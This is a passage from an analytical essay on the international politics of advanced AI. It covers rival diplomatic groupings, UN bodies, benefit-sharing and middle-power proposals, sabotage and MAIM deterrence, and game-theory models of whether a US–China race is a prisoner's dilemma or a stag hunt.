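The two groupings also divide states differently from older alignments. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, the club of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, yet both chose Pax Silica. The United States formally designates Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan as "major non-NATO allies", but all three signed with China. Vietnam disputes China's claims in the South China Sea but still joined WAICO.

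Membership is also a weak guide to whose technology a country uses, whereas in a real bloc it would limit whom a country could buy from. Malaysia joined WAICO and is one of Asia's main sites for data centres full of Nvidia chips. Bean reports that the American government plans to extend Pax Pass to Indonesia, a WAICO member that has not signed up to Pax Silica.

Turbov (2026) goes further in *Beyond the AI arms race*, arguing that the two-camp picture is wrong. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Their priorities had converged on matters such as accountability, data protection and jobs, although the researchers had expected a split along geopolitical lines. He thinks Western governments mistake multi-alignment, or working with several powers at once, for indecision.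 ASEAN, for example, discusses technical standards with Washington, China's governance plans with Beijing and practical training with Delhi.

Turbov is right that many governments want the same things from AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because endorsing accountability in a policy document commits a government to little. Two countries can agree on every principle and still depend on different suppliers, which can cut them off. The lists are better evidence that countries have begun to sort into two blocs than that the blocs are complete. Export controls will probably affect the outcome more than either declaration, since a country that must give up Chinese equipment to get Nvidia chips has to choose between suppliers.

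### What the United Nations can decide

The UN is the only one of these forums where nearly every country already has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.

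Neither body can make a binding rule, inspect a laboratory or punish anyone. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. Both bodies also cover only non-military AI, which excludes much of what makes states compete.

The panel could still be useful if rivals accepted its account of the facts. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, which helped governments negotiate a climate treaty two years later. Emissions kept rising for decades, so agreement on the science was not enough to reduce them.

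The American government dislikes even this limited role. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States voting against. At the Geneva meeting American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who created Pax Silica, has described it as helping to shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that proposed both bodies. According to XYZ, he has complained that the compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty can lead states to pay for inefficient copies of the same technology.

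China gains from this contrast and risks little by promising to support the UN, which has no power to restrain Chinese laboratories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. A seat at the UN or WAICO gives a country such as Togo a hearing and perhaps some training, but no say over what companies in California or Hangzhou build.

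### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Other countries might accept limits on AI in exchange for a share of its benefits. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both included such an offer in their 2024 plans for American or democratic leadership. Under a benefit-sharing deal, the leading powers would give other countries access to advanced models, computing power or a share of the profits. In return, those countries would accept inspections and agree not to build dangerous systems or host projects trying to escape the rules.

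The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In exchange, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, which suggests that many governments will give up the dangerous uses of a technology if they get the useful ones and their neighbours accept the same limits.

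Countries would give up very different amounts by promising not to build superintelligence. Togo would give up nothing, because it could not build it anyway. The UAE has the money and energy for huge data centres, so its promise is worth much more. A deal that paid countries according to the danger they posed would reward them for becoming more dangerous before they signed. If every country were paid equally, most of the money would go to countries that could not build superintelligence themselves. Equal payment might still be worthwhile, because poor countries could otherwise host somebody else's project.

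The main objection, which China could also raise against Amodei's entente, is that nothing makes the leader keep providing the promised benefits once the recipient has given up its alternatives. Access to a model on American servers is especially easy to withdraw. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors ran years behind schedule, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed in 2002 with neither reactor finished.

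The leader could make its promise more credible by handing over things it can't take back, such as chips, but then it would have to trust the recipient. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. So the benefits that recipients can rely on are also the ones most likely to spread dangerous capabilities. Small instalments on both sides would reduce the risk, because neither side would ever have given much more than the other. Money is also safer to hand over than chips. But instalments offer little protection if the leader may soon become so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's restraint.

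### A pact of middle powers against superintelligence

Benefit-sharing leaves the leaders free to build any AI they want. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers, meaning countries with significant economic or military strength that can't match the United States or China, should band together to stop the two superpowers from doing so. They reasoned that middle powers lose however the race ends, because a superpower that wins can dominate them, and if it loses control of its AI, they share the disaster without having had a say.

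Their plan does not need the superpowers' consent at the start:

1. A group of middle powers agrees not to develop superintelligence, and members check that the others are keeping the agreement.
2. Members restrict trade in AI-related goods with countries that stay outside. The pressure increases as more countries join, which gives the remaining ones a growing reason to do the same.
3. If a country carries on towards superintelligence anyway, members treat this as a threat to their own survival and respond together, with force in self-defence as the last resort.

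This proposal has some merit. The United States and China together produce a little over two-fifths of world output, so the rest of the world produces more than the two combined. It also controls much of the chip supply chain. No other proposal gives countries outside the race a way to influence whether anyone builds superintelligence.

The threat may not be credible. The allies with the most leverage over American AI depend too heavily on American protection to use that leverage freely, and several have just signed the Pax Silica declaration. A threat of force would be even less credible, since the targets would be two nuclear powers.

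The pact would also have to restrain both superpowers at about the same time. If its sanctions stopped the American projects but not the Chinese ones, which already manage with few imported chips, the middle powers would have given China the lead. Japan and South Korea would probably abandon the pact long before that point, and Washington could warn them of this outcome from the first day.

A middle-power pact therefore looks more promising if it supports a limit that Washington and Beijing have already accepted. Members could refuse chips, electricity and sites to anyone who broke the limit, and they would be enforcing the superpowers' own agreement instead of defying both.

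## How rivals respond: catching up, sabotage and preventive war

China has more ways to respond to an American lead than any middle power. It has strong AI companies, capable spies and nuclear weapons, and no American protection to lose. Russia is far behind in AI but has skilled hackers and the world's largest nuclear arsenal. If either government believed the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it could spend more on its own AI, copy or steal American work, sabotage it, bomb data centres or go to war.

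### What has happened by late 2026

The mildest response is to invest at home. In 2024 the Chinese state set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. By comparison, Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Money can't quickly replace the chipmaking machines that export controls keep out of China, so the state is also trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light, though it had not yet made a working chip.

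Rivals can catch up faster by training their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use, but it damages nothing, and it stops working if the leader keeps its best model private.

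Rivals can use espionage to obtain what a company keeps private. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A leading model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be more valuable to steal, because a thief with enough chips could run the model at once. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing them. Theft may make war less likely, since a rival that can catch up by stealing has less reason to attack.

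There is also no public evidence that a state has sabotaged a rival's AI project. This is only mildly reassuring, because training runs often go wrong anyway, and a victim might mistake sabotage for a bug. Insiders can sabotage training, as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found in 2024, when it fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model.

States have attacked data centres, but not to stop AI research. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. The attacks interrupted cloud services in the region and showed how vulnerable data centres are to attack.

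No state has gone to war over AI. If AI contributes to a war, Taiwan is a likely place, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. A Chinese blockade would cut off most new American AI chips, although existing data centres would keep running.

### Why a rival might fight when a deal would be better

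War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so in principle some division always exists that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states fight anyway, James Fearon argued in a 1995 article, is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that several apparently different causes of war are commitment problems, and that these problems come from large, rapid shifts in power.

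Suppose a leading state and its rival divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods, starting today. If the rival fights now, it expects 0.4 a period, after allowing for the damage and the risk of losing. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole prize today, and will then be so strong that the rival can expect only 0.15 in each later period.

| Rival's choice | Today | Each of three later periods | Total |
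|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Wait without a guarantee | At most 1 | 0.15 | At most 1.45 |
| Wait with a guarantee of 0.25 | At most 1 | 0.25 | At most 1.75 |

The rival fights even if the leader offers it everything today. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, each side gets 0.4 a period, or 1.6 in total, whereas an even split in every period would give each side 2. The rival can't rely on such a split, because the leader will soon be able to take 0.85 a period and nobody will be able to stop it. If the rival gets everything today, a credible guarantee of more than 0.2 in each of the three later periods would make peace better for it than war, since 1 plus three times 0.2 equals 1.6.

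A lead that looks permanent gives a rival much more reason to attack than one that looks temporary. If the leader's dominance would last only two later periods, war is worth 1.2 to the rival and peace up to 1.3, so the rival waits. If it would last nine, war is worth 4 and peace at most 2.35, so the rival attacks unless it is guaranteed more than a third of the prize.

A slower shift in power also makes war less likely. Suppose the rival could still expect 0.3 a period if it waited until the next period to fight. It could then accept the whole prize today, worth 1, and keep the option of fighting tomorrow, worth 0.9 over the remaining three periods. Its total would be 1.9, so it would have no reason to fight today.

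Nuclear weapons also make waiting more attractive. Waiting is the better choice if fighting is worth less than about 0.36 per period, and a war with a nuclear power would probably be worth far less than that. China's own weapons should protect its later share, unless it expects AI to neutralize its nuclear deterrent, which currently looks unlikely.

Preventive war is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider it especially plausible if the leader in AI will not or cannot credibly promise not to use superintelligence to dominate others. Amodei's 2024 offer to share the benefits of AI included no such guarantee.

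### How states have treated rivals' nuclear programmes

States have faced similar choices when their rivals were building nuclear weapons. During the Second World War the Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for German reactor research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of the German programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents for sabotaging AI.

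The great powers considered attacking each other's nuclear programmes and decided against it. After 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb, but American presidents rejected preventive war. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about stopping the Chinese programme, but Moscow was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

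Weaker countries have had their nuclear programmes attacked. Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that ran until the Gulf War. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. The two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. Most of these attacks delayed the programmes, and the attackers had to consider what they would do when the delay ended.

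No government has bombed the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. The American operations against North Korea after its first nuclear test were cyberattacks. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers in 2025, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either one's data centres would be much riskier than the strike on Osirak. Cyber sabotage has a better record for attackers.

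### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The possibility of sabotage might itself stop states from trying to dominate the world with AI, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Their argument has four steps:

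1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them as well.
2. Rivals would rather disable such a project than wait to find out which of these would happen.
3. They are able to, because advanced AI needs huge data centres and the companies that run them have weak security.
4. The leader can foresee this, so it holds back from a bid for dominance.

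Rivals would begin with espionage, to learn what an AI project was doing. They could then secretly degrade its work, openly attack its computers or power supply, or strike its data centres with missiles. In the worst case, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground, because construction could take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

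Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that neither could attack without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. They also recommend building the centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of escalation means, keeping AI chips away from rogue states, and allowing inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Eventually rivals might share off-switches.

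MAIM differs from MAD in timing, since a state attacks while its rival is still building an advanced AI system, rather than retaliating after a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable system.

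### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

AI improves in small steps, which makes a dangerous advance harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would sabotage American projects if the United States approached superintelligence gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable threshold, when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how bad the attack would have to be.

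The comparison with cyberattacks is of limited help because everyone notices when a power grid fails. AI companies hand research over to their models gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which humans stop being necessary. Rivals may also have little time to react. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, David Abecassis argues that AI doing its own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier red line.

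Rivals also have to see what the other side is doing. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

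Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would be afraid anyway, but a doctrine that makes sabotage the expected response also makes a mistaken intelligence report more dangerous. Inspections would reduce such mistakes, though two states that let each other's inspectors into their most valuable laboratories would already be close to an arms control agreement.

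Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. These objections are strong if the attacker wants to end a country's AI progress, but a rival may only need to delay it. China is six to nine months behind, so an attack that delayed American companies by eight months could remove most or all of their lead, as long as China kept working. The United States could then do the same to China, which might produce the stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

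Sabotage might also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can begin quietly and increase step by step, and that it can deter even if nobody proves who did it. But the quiet steps are the least likely to stop a determined government, and stopping it would require the steps most likely to start a war.

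The threat of sabotage might not deter a determined government at all. Rehman and colleagues noted that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose the leader values success at 100 and the resources needed for the attempt at 20, and sabotage would defeat the attempt seven times in ten. Trying is worth 30 minus 20, or 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To deter the leader, rivals would have to succeed more than eight times in ten or threaten some further punishment. Under MAD, the attacker would lose its cities, which is a far greater loss than a failed project.

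Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still be useful against such a government. The government would have to spend money on defences, might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones, and would reveal its intentions by refusing all talks. These benefits amount to slowing a race, which is less than the paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. Mazarr also thinks the threat creates a perverse incentive to hurry and hide, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike.

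MAIM is least mutual when one side has little AI to lose. Russia could sabotage American data centres without worrying much about its own. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with weak AI might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

### Reducing the temptation to attack

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three approaches to preventing an attack on an AI project. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology or opening its work to scrutiny, so that they have less reason to attack.

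Mazarr's own proposal is that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, gather better intelligence about it, and keep up well enough that neither fears falling decisively behind. They would also spread out, conceal and fortify their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

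Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortification a provocation, and the commitment problem explains how it can both discourage an attack and provoke one. Fortified data centres reduce what a rival can gain by attacking, which favours peace. But they also reduce the share the rival can expect later, because it will no longer be able to stop the leader from abusing its power. A rival that saw fortification under way might decide to strike before it was finished. Resilience is therefore safer when both sides build it at about the same speed and neither is close to superintelligence.

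Mazarr recommends resilience because he expects AI to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. This is the slow shift in the worked example, which gives a rival no reason to fight today. Hendrycks and colleagues have the sudden shift in mind. He and they disagree about deterrence mostly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

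Leaders would have to act on their beliefs about that speed, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that raise or lower the risk of such an attack and applied it to AGI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from this work, in his newsletter Import AI, that telling governments how powerful AI could become might help them prepare but might also convince one of them that it had to attack.

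Scepticism about superintelligence probably makes preventive war less likely for now. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for an intelligence explosion that rivals could plainly see. The United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might accept a similar risk to avoid permanent subjection.

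### Does China behave as if it were in such a race?

A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, would probably buy every advanced chip it could get, concentrate them in a few projects, and keep the results secret. Much of China's behavior looks different. Its companies have given away the weights of many of their best models. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. Forgoing those chips makes sense in a competition lasting decades but would be a serious handicap in a short race.

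China's official plans concentrate on putting AI to use. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had created nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

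There is evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek has long said that it wants to build AGI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Shenzhen chipmaking project is as secretive as a weapons programme, and Beijing is now considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models. The fraudulent accounts reported by Anthropic also suggest that Chinese companies are very determined to keep up, though companies want to keep up with competitors whether or not their government expects a decisive race.

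On balance, China behaves like a country that wants to catch up and stop depending on American suppliers, and that thinks it has time to do so. The chip programme is the strongest evidence of a race, but it is aimed at the end of the decade and would be worth pursuing for commercial reasons alone. It would be a more worrying sign if China suddenly stopped releasing open-weight models, rushed to buy foreign chips at any price, or rushed to move data centres underground.

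This is reassuring for now, because a government that doesn't expect a decisive race has no reason to start a war over one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. It also predicts that China will watch American projects closely and that American companies will struggle to keep their secrets. If the doubters are wrong, however, Beijing could discover this late, when an intelligence explosion was already under way in California. Building more chip factories would then take too long to help, and China could not copy the new models if they were kept private. Its remaining choices would be theft, sabotage, force or a very quick agreement.

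## Cooperation between rivals and the argument for it

A government that waited for an intelligence explosion to begin would have very little time to negotiate. Washington and Beijing could start earlier, while each still has something the other wants. In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane described cooperation as mutual adjustment, in which each government changes its policy to take account of what the other wants. He called it harmony if both would have done the same thing anyway. The American and Chinese governments both want to stop terrorists from making viruses with AI, and neither needs a promise from the other before it acts. Tegmark's plan for separate national safety standards relies on harmony.

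Cooperation also differs from submission, in which only the weaker side adjusts. Amodei's 2024 plan is closer to submission, because only China would stop competing. An unequal deal can still be cooperation if each side gives up something it wanted and could have kept.

### Forms of cooperation, from shallow to deep

In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed defining the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The table lists the main options for AI in rough order of depth.

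| Form | What each state would do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Tell the other when its AI causes serious harm or escapes control | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| Shared testing practice | Explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities | The 1958 Geneva conference, where Soviet and Western scientists compared ways to detect nuclear tests |
| Limits on particular uses | Keep AI out of certain decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons | The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture |
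| Limits on training | Cap the compute or the capabilities of new models | The 1972 cap on American and Soviet missile launchers |
| Moratorium | Stop developing more capable AI until agreed conditions are met | The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 |
| Joint project | Build advanced AI together and share control of it | The International Space Station |

The biggest step is from limits on uses to limits on training, because limits on uses alone let each state build AI as fast as it likes. A limit on uses is also easy to abandon in wartime, since a state that accepts one still has the capability. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 even though it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons.

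Shallow cooperation can lead to deeper cooperation. Scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests, and a moratorium on testing began that autumn. It ended three years later, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt

The usual argument against limiting AI development is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If both build them, neither can take anything and each has wasted 1. Applied to the United States and China, with the American payoff first, this gives:

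| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **US races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States loses 1 by racing and 2 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China. Both end up with −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise unless it expects to be punished later. The dilemma can also lead to sabotage, which is worse than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-round version in which the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would give both the most economic growth.

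Now suppose that AI might escape human control if either country races, and that this danger costs each of them 2 on average:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Racing against a country that holds back now has a payoff of −1, so neither side wants to cheat on a deal that the other is keeping. But if China is racing, the United States still does better by racing too (−3 rather than −4), because the danger exists either way and holding back would add defeat to it. This is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer if everyone stays at his post, but who may each run off after a hare. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

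A stag hunt requires less trust when the danger is worse. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the harm to each country is 4, the figure falls to 25%, and if the harm is 10, it falls to 10%. So two governments that are very afraid of losing control of AI don't need to trust each other much. This works only if the danger threatens both countries, whichever one causes it.

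### Two models of restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. AGI built at the accelerated pace is riskier, and both countries have the same beliefs about the risks and benefits. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting AGI once it exists.

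They find that countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they see in going faster. When the risk is greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. For example, suppose A is 10, B is 4, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that riskier AGI harms both countries equally, whichever one builds it.

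| Cost of riskier AGI to each country | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | At baseline while the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2 |

At a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 3, they are in a stag hunt. At 5, each country stays at the baseline pace even if the other accelerates, because it still has a 30% chance of winning the race and building the safer kind of AGI.

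*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In its model, each state either pauses or races. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states lose C. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of this and pausing carries none. It bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

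Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race where speed matters a lot (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1 in Roussel and colleagues' model). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.5. By the model's formulas, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6. If C is lower, each state races whatever the other does. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

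C is therefore how much worse a government thinks losing control of AI would be than losing the race, measured in units of the value of winning. Most people who picture loss of control as human extinction would put C far above 8.9, but a government that pictures it as an expensive accident might put C below 1.6.

A credible promise to share AI's benefits partly substitutes for fear of losing control. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the limits of the stag hunt fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state has a clear lead, the follower must fear losing control more before a pause will hold. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause.

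Both models may overstate the case for restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause removes all the danger and one of the two states still wins superintelligence afterwards, so the "moratorium" is a slower, perfectly safe race. The high threshold of 8.9 also depends on a pausing state having an 18% chance of beating one that races. If it had no chance, it would gain nothing by pausing alone, however great the danger, and the stag hunt would have no upper limit. Both models also treat each country as a single player that sets its own pace, but the American government currently sets no limit on how fast the country's AI companies move.

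Roussel and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume, because AI is increasingly seen as dangerous. They cite open letters from scientists, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments founded. The evidence about researchers and the public is reasonable, but the evidence about governments is outdated for the United States. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

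### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should want to avoid the race. They borrow their first two premises from the advocates of racing and don't defend them:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would do.
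3. A rival would therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.
4. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control.
5. Even if the state kept control, whoever directed the AI might become too powerful for democracy to survive.
6. So informed states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to, as in a stag hunt.
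7. Inspections could give them enough confidence to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions to the third premise. A rival would not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win the race itself. The first exception contradicts the second premise, and they think the project would be too big to keep secret. The third describes a close race, which is not what advocates of a wide American lead want.

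This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because he can't claim both that superintelligence would overwhelm the Chinese armed forces and that Beijing would calmly watch the United States build it. The argument has less force against the many American officials who only want better technology than China's, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate position. Their case is also weaker if the first premise is false, as Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence suggest it is. Racing would then be less likely to cause a war, but the winner would also gain less.

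Later events have weakened the seventh step most. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Inspections have tended to work under those conditions. Two years later, the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use similar ones to do their research, so inspectors would face the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe described. In a stag hunt, restraint depends on whether verification can overcome that difficulty.

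### A rival that doubts the danger, cheats or gambles

The race is a stag hunt only if both governments fear its outcome. If Washington believes the second payoff table above and Beijing believes the first, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington will expect this and race too, even though it thinks the result will be terrible. The need for both to share this fear is the best argument for exchanging test results early, since a government is more likely to believe its own scientists when they repeat a rival's experiment than to believe the rival.

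A false belief that the other side will race does the same damage. Qian argues that Americans often overrate Chinese AI because they mistake announced ambitions for achievements, and that the resulting fear of losing could be a permanent argument against slowing down. In that case, China would have trouble reassuring Washington even if it held back.

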